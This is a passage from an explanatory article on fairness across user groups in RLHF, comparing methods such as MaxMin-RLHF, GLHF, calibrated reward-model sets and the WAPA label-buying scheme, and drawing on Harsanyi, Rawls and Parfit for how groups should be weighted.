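The average favors the long positive review, and the max-min rule favors the short positive one. In the GPT-2 experiment, MaxMin-RLHF likewise produced reviews that were both positive and concise. Chakraborty and colleagues report these results as charts without exact scores. The test is fairly easy because one review can satisfy both groups. If one group wanted only A and the other only B, with equally strong preferences, the rule could do no better from a uniform start than return each half the time.

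They also tested Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. The groups in the first pair disagreed about whether answers should suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, those in the second about whether they should be concise or thorough, and those in the third about whether they should be friendly or unfriendly.

For the schoolchild and PhD groups, they trained single reward models on different mixtures of users. The last column below is calculated from their results.

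| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Average, groups weighted equally | Average, weighted by training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model did worse than guessing on the minority. But a developer who tested each model on held-out data with the same mix of users would see 68.6% accuracy for the balanced model and 68.9% for the 10:1 model, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

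Expectation-maximization assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table shows win rates by each group's standards, with the majority in the 10:1 condition listed first.

| Training | Schoolchild / PhD | Concise / thorough | Friendly / unfriendly |
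|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the minority, but some of that improvement probably came from balanced data, since its reward models were learned from 60 users split evenly between the groups. The 1:1 model is therefore the fairer comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF beats it by 1 to 8 points. It is encouraging that MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six cases, but each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points.

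The experiment also didn't test whether the method can find a small group among real people. Clustering was unusually easy because each group had 30 users and the groups' instructions contrasted sharply. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated a less clear-cut case with 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Their clusters matched the true groups only moderately well, yet separate reward models were right 67.9% of the time, versus 46.9% for a single model. The paper calls one group the majority, but all three had 20 members. The researchers did not train a policy.

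### When group rewards are not comparable

A rule that protects the group with the lowest reward assumes that a reward of 1 means the same for every group. Preference data cannot establish this, because adding 3 to a group's score for every response changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted choices. Suppose the majority scores A at 2 and B at 0, while the minority scores B two points above A. The table shows what the max-min policy does when the penalty is weak and the starting policy is uniform.

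| Minority's scores for A and B | Group with the lowest reward | Response the policy favors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Depends on the policy | Neither |
| 3 and 5 | Always the majority | A |
| −3 and −1 | Always the minority | B |

All three rows fit the same preference data equally well. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn in *MPO* that if one group's rewards are lower for every response, the max-min policy will depend largely on that group and ignore the rest.

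Log loss has a natural zero, but it can still give too much influence to a group that no model can predict well. Suppose group 1 chooses A 90% of the time and group 2 chooses at random. Group 2's loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the model predicts 50%, and it rises as the prediction moves away from that. Minimizing the worst-group loss therefore gives a prediction of 50%, even though group 2 has no preference. This raises group 1's loss to 0.693, from a possible 0.325.

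*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) argues that the usual worst-group objective can fail badly when some groups have noisy labels. One remedy is to minimize the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss it could have. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) develops this approach. In the example, minimizing the largest regret gives a prediction of about 72%, and each group's loss is 0.10 above its own minimum.

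Wang and colleagues make a similar correction to rewards. Their normalization effectively subtracts the best value each group could attain on a prompt after the penalty, so adding a constant to a group's scores does not change the result. Maximizing the lowest normalized reward is the same as minimizing the largest alignment gap.

The resulting policy is a weighted geometric average of the groups' own best policies, so the developer can combine existing models without more reinforcement learning. Geometric averaging favors compromises. Suppose the majority's policy writes long positive reviews 90% of the time, short positive reviews 9% and short negative reviews 1%, while the minority's policy writes them 1%, 9% and 90% of the time, in the same order. With equal weights, an ordinary average would write short positive reviews 9% of the time, but the geometric average would write them 32% of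 the time.

Normalization doesn't make the strength of people's feelings comparable. In a Bradley–Terry model, a large score gap means that a group chooses consistently. A group may agree almost unanimously on a trivial matter of style yet be divided about something that matters to every member.

### Minimum welfare floors

A developer can also set a minimum average reward for one group and otherwise serve the wider population. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) maximizes the population's reward subject to such a floor for a protected group. The method adds λ times the protected group's reward to the population's reward and raises λ until the policy meets the floor.

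An absolute floor has the same problem as the max-min rule, because adding a constant to the protected group's scores changes whether the policy meets the floor. Latham and Moharrami point out that a floor on the improvement over the starting policy avoids this. In the example with score gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions, if the minority must do no worse than under a uniform starting policy, the policy has to return B at least half the time. If the minority can lose up to 0.5, the policy can return A up to 73% of the time.

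Their guarantees cover the average over a known set of prompts, so a group could meet its floor overall and still do badly on some subjects. They also require linear reward models and separate feedback from the protected group. The developer has to justify the level of the floor on other grounds.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposes judging a policy by how close each group comes to its own best attainable outcome. A group that is hard to satisfy then has a lower target, so it doesn't automatically dominate the objective.

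The analysis assumes that every response to a prompt gives a user some utility between 0 and 1. A group's benchmark is the highest average utility its members could get from a fixed lottery over responses, within a limit on how far the lottery may move from a starting model. The group's distortion is that benchmark divided by the average utility the policy actually gives the group. A distortion of 1 means that the group gets the benchmark utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it gets half.

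The GLHF method keeps one lottery for each group. Groups may overlap, so a user can count both as a parent and as someone who works from home. GLHF serves each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups, then updates those lotteries after the user compares two responses. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

With unlimited comparisons, every group's distortion is at most

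(s/2) × (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1)

Here s measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility.

| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Highest distortion | Share of the benchmark guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |

The guarantee gets weaker as people become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better response shows which one is better but not by how much. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case, where group membership is unrelated to preferences. If a group's members share a favorite response and the policy can move far enough to return it, the distortion approaches 1. A group whose members all prefer concise answers could therefore do much better than the table indicates.

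With limited data, the error for each group depends on how many comparisons come from that group. If a group makes up 2% of users, estimating its preferences as precisely as the whole population's takes about 50 times as many comparisons overall. Adding more groups increases the number of comparisons needed relatively little.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured results on people held out of training. The main alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, finds a maximal lottery for the whole population.

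| Policy | Average distortion of the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |
| Random coffee | 1.12 |

The worst-off group did better with a random coffee than with either method that learned a single lottery for everyone. Those methods raised average satisfaction but made several groups worse off. In a second study, which used simulated ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue, GLHF's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning. Both studies are exploratory, and neither involved training a language model. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data.

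The approach answers the objection about hard-to-satisfy groups but relies on strong assumptions. Utilities need a meaningful zero, because adding 0.5 to outcomes of 0.2 and 0.1 changes their ratio from 2 to about 1.17. The guarantee also assumes everyone has the same s. The system must know a user's groups both in training and in use. If two groups want opposite responses and the system cannot tell them apart, any single lottery will give at least one of them no more than half its best outcome.

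### A calibrated set of reward models

Halpern and colleagues use a set of weighted reward functions instead of defining groups. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of functions favoring A equals the share of annotators who do. They measure the error as the average squared difference between these shares. If 90% of annotators favor A, a single function that favors A has an error of 0.01 on that pair. Ten equally weighted functions have zero error if nine favor A and one favors B.

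Each function produces its own policy. If the system picks a policy at random according to the weights, users will see B about a tenth of the time, even if training makes each policy give the same answer almost every time. The system could also show answers from several policies or choose the one that best matches a user's stated preference.

The method requires several people to judge the same pair, but not a record of who made each judgment. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions required grows only in proportion to 1/error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they add functions one at a time, training each on the disagreement that the existing set does not explain.

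They tested this on four datasets, including HelpSteer2, using Llama models with eight billion parameters. In many cases, a set of two to four reward functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function that always picks one response in each pair could achieve. Using a set can preserve the proportion of people who prefer each response through policy training. The results don't show that a set predicts these proportions better than an ordinary reward model, since a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict that 90% of people prefer one response.

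A calibrated set may still not represent real groups. The two populations that ranked A, B and C differently produce the same pairwise shares, so a set could match the data perfectly while containing viewpoints that nobody holds. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data is not enough to determine how many people would put each response first.

Small minorities also have little effect on the squared error. Leaving out a group of 2% that always disagrees with everyone else adds only 0.0004. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outlier functions, those that disagree with the population unusually often, without greatly increasing the error. This helps exclude extreme views. But if 10% of people always prefer the opposite response, the function that represents them disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's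 function. A rule that removes functions with more than twice the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's function.

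## Choosing whose labels to buy

A developer with a limited budget has to decide whom to ask for feedback, and may let a language model predict everyone else's answers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this decision, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). WAPA buys people's judgments, or labels, where they would most improve the training data. It gives extra weight to people whose preferences the model predicts badly, and to any group the developer chooses to favor.

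### Whose answers AI predicts badly

AI-predicted labels are cheap, but they are more accurate for some people than for others. In *SocioBench* (2025), language models answered sociological surveys in the role of particular respondents. They generally matched 30% to 40% of the answers, and did worse for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania. *SimBench* (2025) found that accuracy dropped most when models simulated groups defined by how religious their members are, although it deliberately used questions that divide groups.

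In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. When given no information about the annotator, the models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding a demographic profile often made instruction-tuned models less accurate for minorities. Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking these models to judge as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

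Models can also exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their group. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. A model would therefore probably predict the wrong answers for a conservative with liberal views on gender.

### From prediction error to welfare

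WAPA starts with a set of people, each described by a profile, and a set of comparisons for each person. For each comparison, a small base model predicts the probability that the person prefers response A. The developer can replace some of these predictions with the person's real choices, then trains on the mixture.

Ding and colleagues measure error with the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the choice, where A counts as 1 and B as 0. If the model gives A a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.01 when the person picks A and 0.81 when the person picks B. Unlike log loss, it can never exceed 1. A bought label has no error, so with M comparisons per person,

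utility of person i = 1 − (1/M) × Σ (expected Brier loss on each comparison not bought)

Utility here means the accuracy of the training data about a person. It does not measure how satisfied the person is with the assistant. The developer chooses the labels that maximize

welfare = Σ w_i × (U_i + ε)^ρ / ρ

U_i is the person's utility and ε is a small positive shift, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. The weight w_i is γ times as large for members of a chosen target group as for everyone else. The parameter ρ, which cannot exceed 1, controls how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1, only the weighted average matters. Lower values put more emphasis on people with low utility. At ρ = 0, a logarithm replaces the power.

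This is a version of the power mean, a family of averages that includes several well-known welfare functions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), ρ = 0 gives the product of utilities, known as Nash welfare, and the limit as ρ goes to minus infinity gives the lowest utility. The paper credits Cyrus Cousins with a set of axioms that only power means satisfy.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that there is no clearly neutral way to turn a loss into a utility, and proposes minimizing a measure of total harm instead. Suppose two people have average losses of 0.01 and 0.04. Minimizing the sum of their squared losses would give the second person four times the weight of the first. WAPA with ρ = −5 would give the second person only 1.13 times the weight, because their utilities, 0.99 and 0.96, are nearly equal.

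### What each label is worth

The value of a label is approximately the product of three factors:

(expected error removed / M) × w_i × (U_i + ε)^(ρ − 1)

With ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a person at utility 0.6 gets (1.4/1.1)^6, or about 4.25, times the weight of a person at 0.9. The ratio would be 8.5 if the shift ε were 0.1 and 2.8 if it were 1, so choosing the shift is partly a decision about how much inequality matters, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

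The table compares three labels the developer could buy, with γ set to 2 and the disadvantage factor scaled to 1 at a utility of 0.9.

| Person | Expected error removed | Assigned priority | Disadvantage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the target group, utility 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| In the target group, utility 0.9 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Outside the target group, utility 0.6 | 0.45 | 1 | 4.25 | 1.91 |

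The developer first buys the label that removes the least error, because it comes from the person the model predicts worst. Once purchases have raised that person's utility to 0.7, the disadvantage factor is 2.52 and a label removing the same amount of error is worth only 1.13, so the developer then buys the target member's label first.

WAPA repeats this step until the budget runs out. Each further label from the same person is worth no more than the last, because WAPA buys that person's most informative labels first and their disadvantage shrinks with every purchase. Always buying the most valuable remaining label therefore gives the highest total welfare for the budget. A greedy rule like this can fail when one purchase makes another more valuable.

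That proof applies to estimated welfare. Nobody knows how much error a label will remove before buying it, so WAPA asks several larger "reference" models to predict each person's choice. If the base model gives A a probability p and the reference models give it an average probability μ, the expected error is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p² = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

When p is 90%, the estimate is 0.57 if the reference models average 30%, and 0.09 if they also average 90%. The greedy rule would be just as optimal for the estimated objective even if the reference predictions were random numbers.

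The term μ(1 − μ) is largest when the reference models' predictions are uncertain, so some of the budget goes to people who may have no stable preference. If someone chooses by tossing a coin, a prediction of 50% is already perfect, but WAPA still counts a purchased label as removing an error of 0.25.

### When the average misses a minimum standard

A developer might promise each group a minimum accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average utility can leave some groups below that minimum even when the budget is large enough for every group to reach it.

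The proof uses two people, each a group of one, with one comparison each and enough money for one label. The first person has a utility of 0.6 and a promised minimum of 1, and the second has a utility and a promised minimum of 0.3. Buying the first person's label keeps both promises and gives an average utility of 0.65. A developer who maximizes the average would buy the second person's label instead, which raises the average to 0.80 but leaves the first person at 0.6, below the promised minimum.

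The neglected person in this example is the better-off one, and a rule that protected the person with the lowest utility would lead to the same purchase. The theorem therefore supports using weights for commitments the developer has already made, but it provides little evidence about whether averaging neglects the disadvantaged.

Ding and colleagues also prove that if a budget can meet every group's minimum, some set of group weights leads to a purchase that meets them all. In the example, the first person's weight must be more than 1.75 times the second's. But finding the right weights requires knowing the true errors, and a single γ for one target group may not be enough when several groups have minimums.

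If ρ is low enough, WAPA maximizes the lowest utility whatever the weights, provided that only one set of purchases achieves that maximum. For example, with 77 people, γ at 2, and a lowest utility of 0.871 under the best allocation and 0.870 under the next best, the theorem guarantees this result only when ρ is below about −6,000, so a ρ of −5 reflects a mild concern for inequality by comparison.

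### Simulated personas

The main experiments used Roleplay, a dataset from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) for training personalized assistants. Language models wrote the profiles, questions and responses, and decided which response each persona would prefer. When a profile left a preference open, a model picked a response at random and added a detail to the profile to justify it. This reduced the uncertainty of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly like going from a choice that comes out the same way 66% of the time to one that does so 97% of the time. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much. The personas are therefore probably more predictable and less divided than real people.

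Ding and colleagues used four regional collections of 67 to 77 personas, each with more than 600 comparisons per persona. The base model was Qwen3-4B, and the reference models were larger ones from Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek. The target group was a random tenth of the personas. Each method could buy 20% of the labels, which meant looking up the answers in the dataset.

Methods for choosing labels usually look for items that would teach a model the most on average, whoever supplies them. The experiment included several:

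- **Entropy** picks comparisons on which the base model is least certain.
- **Reference disagreement** picks those on which the reference models differ most.
- **BAL-PM** combines disagreement between models with a preference for varied prompts.
- **Active preference learning** picks pairs for which a preference-tuned model most strongly favors one response.

The table shows utility for the African personas. Entropy, reference disagreement and the second version of WAPA used γ = 2 and ρ = −5.

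| Method | Average | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Active preference learning | 82.9% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Entropy | 86.8% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| BAL-PM | 87.0% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| Reference disagreement | 87.4% | 83.2% | 90.9% |
| WAPA, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, γ = 2 and ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
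| Best possible with all answers known | 96.7% | 95.1% | 99.6% |

Random purchases removed about a fifth of the error, as expected. WAPA removed almost half and led on all three measures in all four collections. Active preference learning did worse than random purchases, probably because a model tends to make fewer mistakes where it is confident. Its inventors designed it for a different task, one with repeated rounds of training.

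Group priority had a much stronger effect than concern for inequality. With ρ at 1, doubling γ gave the target group more than a third of the budget and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the lowest tenth by less than 0.3 points. Changing ρ had little effect because the personas' utilities were so similar. Before any purchases, a persona at the average of the lowest tenth would have had only about 1.25 times the weight of one at the overall average.

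Much of WAPA's lead also came from access to better models. The reference models' average prediction was more accurate than the base model's, so a developer could use it to fill in the missing labels. Filling in every label this way, without buying any, gave the African personas an average utility of 85.3%, almost as high as buying a random fifth of the labels and keeping the base model's predictions for the rest. When Ding and colleagues filled in the missing labels this way for every method, with equal weights and ρ = 1, WAPA's lead in average utility over the best alternative tested fell from about 3 points to between 0.2 and 0.6. Its lead for the lowest tenth disappeared in three of the four collections. WAPA apparently spent much of its budget correcting mistakes that the reference models could have corrected for free.

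### Real survey answers

Ding and colleagues also tested WAPA on 3,130 real respondents from four regions in OpinionQA, the test built from US opinion polls. Each person had answered 30 questions with three to five options. WAPA's average utility was about 3 points above the best alternative in each region, but reference disagreement did about one point better for the target group in the South.

The AI predictions were very poor. The base model's average utility was 42% to 44%, while giving every option the same probability would have scored at least 60%. After WAPA had bought a fifth of the labels, average utility was still below 60% in every region. A developer who bought a random fifth and used equal probabilities for the rest would have scored at least 68%. The base model was badly overconfident, and on at least a fifth of the answers it put almost all its probability on an option the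 person did not choose.

The survey results also show how much relying on estimates reduces WAPA's benefit. Changing γ from 1 to 2 and ρ from 1 to −5 would have raised the lowest tenth by 16 to 18 points if the developer had known everyone's answers. With estimated errors, the same change raised it by only 1 to 3 points. Respondents differed far more in utility than the personas did, so there was plenty of inequality to correct, but the reference models were poor at identifying who was badly predicted.

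### After training

Ding and colleagues trained the base model on each Roleplay mixture with DPO and tested its predictions on new comparisons. With γ at 2 and ρ at −5, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the gap in average utility between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on the dataset's own labels. BAL-PM recovered 50% to 59%, and entropy 40% to 49%.

The gap was only 1.6 points, however. For the African personas in the training data, utility was 83.4% with AI labels and 85.0% with the dataset's labels, and WAPA reached 84.8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment on two collections with Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was about 6 points and WAPA recovered only 28% to 33% of it. WAPA's gain in points was larger with Llama, so the percentage of the gap recovered is a poor way to compare models.

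Giving the target group extra priority did not clearly improve the trained policy's utility for that group. With ρ at 1, doubling γ lowered the policy's utility for the group by 0.10 points in both collections tested. With ρ at −5, the same change raised it by 0.05 points in one collection and had almost no effect in the other. These differences come from single training runs and may be noise. The target group was also a random tenth of personas, so it had no shared preference for the policy to learn. A real minority with distinctive tastes might benefit more from extra labels, but the experiment cannot test this.

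Thirteen people also ranked the policies' written answers by how well they suited the personas. On average, WAPA ranked about the same as the policy trained on all the dataset's labels, and better than random selection and entropy. But the researchers selected the cases partly for readability, and where several people ranked the same answers, they agreed on only 48% of pairs, about what chance would produce.

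### When the models share a blind spot

WAPA finds errors by comparing the base model with the reference models, so it can miss errors that they all make. Suppose that on every comparison, every model predicts that each of two people will choose A 90% of the time. The prediction is right for the first person, but the second chooses A only 10% of the time.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
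| Estimated error per label | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True error per label | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Estimated utility | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| True utility | 0.91 | 0.27 |

With ρ at −5, the true figures would make the second person's next label worth about 300 times as much as the first person's, but WAPA values the two labels equally. It would assign a higher value to a label from someone about whom the reference models are merely uncertain, since an average prediction of 50% gives an estimated error of 0.41. The second person's remaining comparisons then enter the training data with the wrong answer favored. Lowering ρ doesn't help, because the second person doesn't appear disadvantaged. Raising γ helps because the developer sets it directly, but the developer has to suspect the problem first.

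Using reference models from several companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if their errors were random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

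Neither of those studies tested preferences, but the offensiveness ratings come closer. Occhipinti and colleagues found the same lean toward White and college-educated annotators across models from five families, and demographic profiles could hurt results even with larger models. WAPA also gives its models a profile of each person, though a much more detailed one. WAPA still beat the original alternatives when Ding and colleagues removed any one or two of the three reference models. This suggests that no single model was essential, but it cannot rule out an error common to all three.

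A developer can check for blind spots by first buying a small random sample of labels from each group and comparing the answers with the models' predictions. Ten labels would be enough to expose the problem in the example. If the second person chose B nine times, the chance of at least that many under the models' predictions would be about one in 100 million. Subtler errors need larger samples. Detecting an average error of 0.15 where the models imply 0.09 would take roughly 100 labels, which members of a group could supply together. WAPA as tested chooses the whole batch before any answers come in, so it cannot use them to correct its choices.

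## Whom the evaluation should stand for

Each method so far requires someone to choose group weights, a group to protect or a standard of correctness. Experiments can show the consequences of a choice, but whether it is right is an ethical question, and developers have at least six defensible answers.

Suppose an assistant drafts letters between landlords and tenants. Landlords make up 80% of its users and tenants 20%. In the city it serves, 5% of adults are landlords, 35% are tenants and 60% are neither. New feedback teaches it to write more firmly. This lowers the loss on landlords' judgments by 0.10, raises it on tenants' judgments by 0.06 and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

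| Whose judgments count | Weights (landlords / tenants / others) | Value of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current users | 80% / 20% / 0% | +0.068 |
| The whole population | 5% / 35% / 60% | −0.016 |
| Everyone affected | 12.5% / 87.5% / 0% | −0.040 |
| Each group equally | A third each | +0.013 |
| The worst off (here, tenants) | 0% / 100% / 0% | −0.060 |
| Qualified judges | None by group | Depends on the judges |

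Current users are the people the developer serves, and their judgments are the easiest to collect. But weighting groups by their share of current users favors those the product already suits. If half the tenants stopped using it because the letters were too harsh, landlords' share of the users would rise to 89%, and harsh letters would score even better. The developer must also choose whether to count users or how much they use the product. If each landlord writes five letters for every one a tenant writes, landlords account for 95% of the letters.

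Weighting by the whole population counts every adult equally and doesn't reward a product for driving people away. It suits a service that almost everyone will use or be affected by. Here, though, 60% of the weight goes to people with no stake in the letters. An assistant sold worldwide also has no obvious population to match.

The case for counting everyone affected is that people who bear the consequences of a decision should have some influence on it, including tenants who only receive the letters. Ideally, each person's weight would depend on how much they have at stake. The headcount in the table is a crude substitute, since a tenant facing eviction has more to lose than a landlord complaining about noise. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody can list all the people affected, and asking them how much they have at stake encourages them to exaggerate.

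Giving each group equal weight keeps small groups from being overlooked, but it treats individuals unequally. In the example, each landlord counts seven times as much as each tenant. The result also depends on how the groups are defined.

Giving priority to the worst off assumes that a benefit matters more when it goes to people who have less. Those people are hard to identify, because the people whose preferences a model predicts worst may have quite comfortable lives.

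Qualified judges are the natural choice when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a letter gives the legal period of notice. Weights should then depend on accuracy, even when the correct answer is unpopular. But housing lawyers have no special insight into how friendly a letter should be. Someone also has to decide who is qualified.

### Averaging, the least advantaged and priority

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for averaging. Imagine choosing between two societies without knowing which person you will be, but with an equal chance of being each. A rational chooser, by the usual axioms of decision theory, maximizes expected utility. With n people, each person's utility has a probability of 1/n, so

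expected utility = (1/n) × Σ u_i

Harsanyi argues that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would judge it by the average utility of everyone in it. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this result follows without any additional ethical assumptions, so the equal weights come from the equal chances. Applied to an evaluation, the argument gives each group a weight equal to its share of the people concerned, but it does not determine who those people are.

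The philosopher John Rawls thought that averaging treats society as if it were one large person. Someone can sensibly accept a painful treatment in exchange for a longer life, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When one group is harmed and another benefits, nobody has been compensated. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objects that utilitarianism extends one person's principle of choice to everyone, and so does not take seriously "the plurality and distinctness of individuals". His difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

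Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own position, but he did not give them equal chances of occupying each one. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that this disagreement is moral, though people often mistake it for a technical one. Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls leaves out probabilities to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. A developer therefore cannot use a theorem about rational choice to decide which of them to follow.

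*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) defines a position between the two, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike the difference principle, it allows a large enough benefit to the better off to outweigh a small one to the worse off. Parfit describes a world divided into two halves that are unaware of each other, where either half the people are at a level of 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140.

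For each rule, the table shows the level that would rank equally with the unequal outcome if everyone had it. A figure below 140 means the equal outcome ranks higher under that rule.

| Rule | Equivalent level | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 150 | Unequal |
| Mild priority: a unit at 100 counts twice as much as one at 200 | 141 | Unequal, narrowly |
| Stronger priority: a unit at 100 counts four times as much | 133 | Equal |
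| Rank weights: 70% for the worse-off half, 30% for the other | 130 | Equal |
| Only the least advantaged count | 100 | Equal |

The Priority View can support either outcome, depending on how quickly the importance of a benefit falls as people become better off. Parfit says this is a matter of judgment. A developer who adopts the view still has to choose a number for that rate, just as they would have to choose the parameters of a welfare function.

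The rank weights are a different compromise, defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak. A person's weight depends on their place in the ranking, not on their absolute level. Buchak argues that people who did not know their own position would choose such a rule. Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her argument gives these people information about their chances that her own ideals, including impartiality, rule out.

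Parfit's Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism also applies to some measures of fairness in AI. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that a disaster would make things better in one way if it brought the better off down to everyone else's level, even though nobody gained. The Priority View avoids this objection because, on that view, only people's absolute levels of well-being matter. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude, where it is hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down.

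The same objection applies to scoring a model by the gap between groups. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for another. Raising the lower loss to 0.7 closes the gap but helps nobody. The worst-group loss stays at 0.7, so that measure neither rewards nor penalizes the change, even though the first group is worse off. A sum of everyone's losses, with extra weight for badly served people, would penalize the change.

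Protecting the worst-served group can also be a form of caution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A developer who does not know the mix of users might choose a robust lottery to avoid the worst case. That reason would disappear if a survey later established the mix, but a developer who thinks that badly served people have the strongest claim would still protect them.

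### Prediction loss is not welfare

These arguments are about how well people's lives go. Parfit assumes that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, whoever receives it. He points out that without this assumption, it makes no sense to ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Prediction loss does not meet this assumption because it measures how well a model predicts a choice, not how much the choice matters.

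Suppose one group prefers bulleted lists, while a group of blind users prefers plain paragraphs because their screen readers garble tables. For each group, training raises the predicted probability of the preferred response from 50% to 90%, so the loss falls by 0.588. The drop is the same even though the blind users get a page they can use, which is a much larger benefit than the slightly tidier page the other group gets.

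Loss functions also give equal improvements in probability different weights. Under log loss, raising the probability of someone's choice from 10% to 11% counts about five times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Under the Brier loss, it counts 1.8 times as much. These ratios come from rules for scoring forecasts, and nobody chose them on moral grounds, although they resemble giving priority to the worst off.

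Part of each argument holds. Harsanyi's argument supports equal weight per person if a unit of loss means about the same to the average member of each group, which is plausible for matters of style. It fails when a minority has much more at stake. In the earlier example, loss fell by 0.588 on 2% of the evaluation, so the average fell by only 0.012. If the subject mattered ten times as much to that minority as to everyone else, a loss weighted by importance would fall by about 0.12, the same as if everyone's loss on an ordinary subject fell by 0.12.

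The difference principle transfers less easily. Parfit notes that Rawls applied it only to the basic structure of society, and only together with principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity. A chatbot's tone is not part of that structure, though the comparison would fit better if people depended on assistants for schooling or access to public services. Rawls also applied the principle to a representative member of the worst-off group, so, like worst-group loss, it does not directly protect the worst-off individual.

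The Priority View needs a measure of how well off people are. Parfit asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, worse off at the time, or in more urgent need. A rich person with a rare illness could be the worst served by a medical assistant and still have had a better life than most. The developer should give that person's questions extra weight if urgency matters, but probably not if whole lives matter. A high prediction loss doesn't establish that someone is in urgent need or has had a worse life.

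Developers could measure welfare more directly by asking people how much the difference between two responses matters, whether the response solved their problem, and how much harm a bad one would have caused. People might exaggerate, and answers from different groups might not be comparable, but a rough measure of importance is probably better than assuming that every comparison matters equally.

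### What the annotators are there to do

The right evaluation also depends on why developers consult annotators at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

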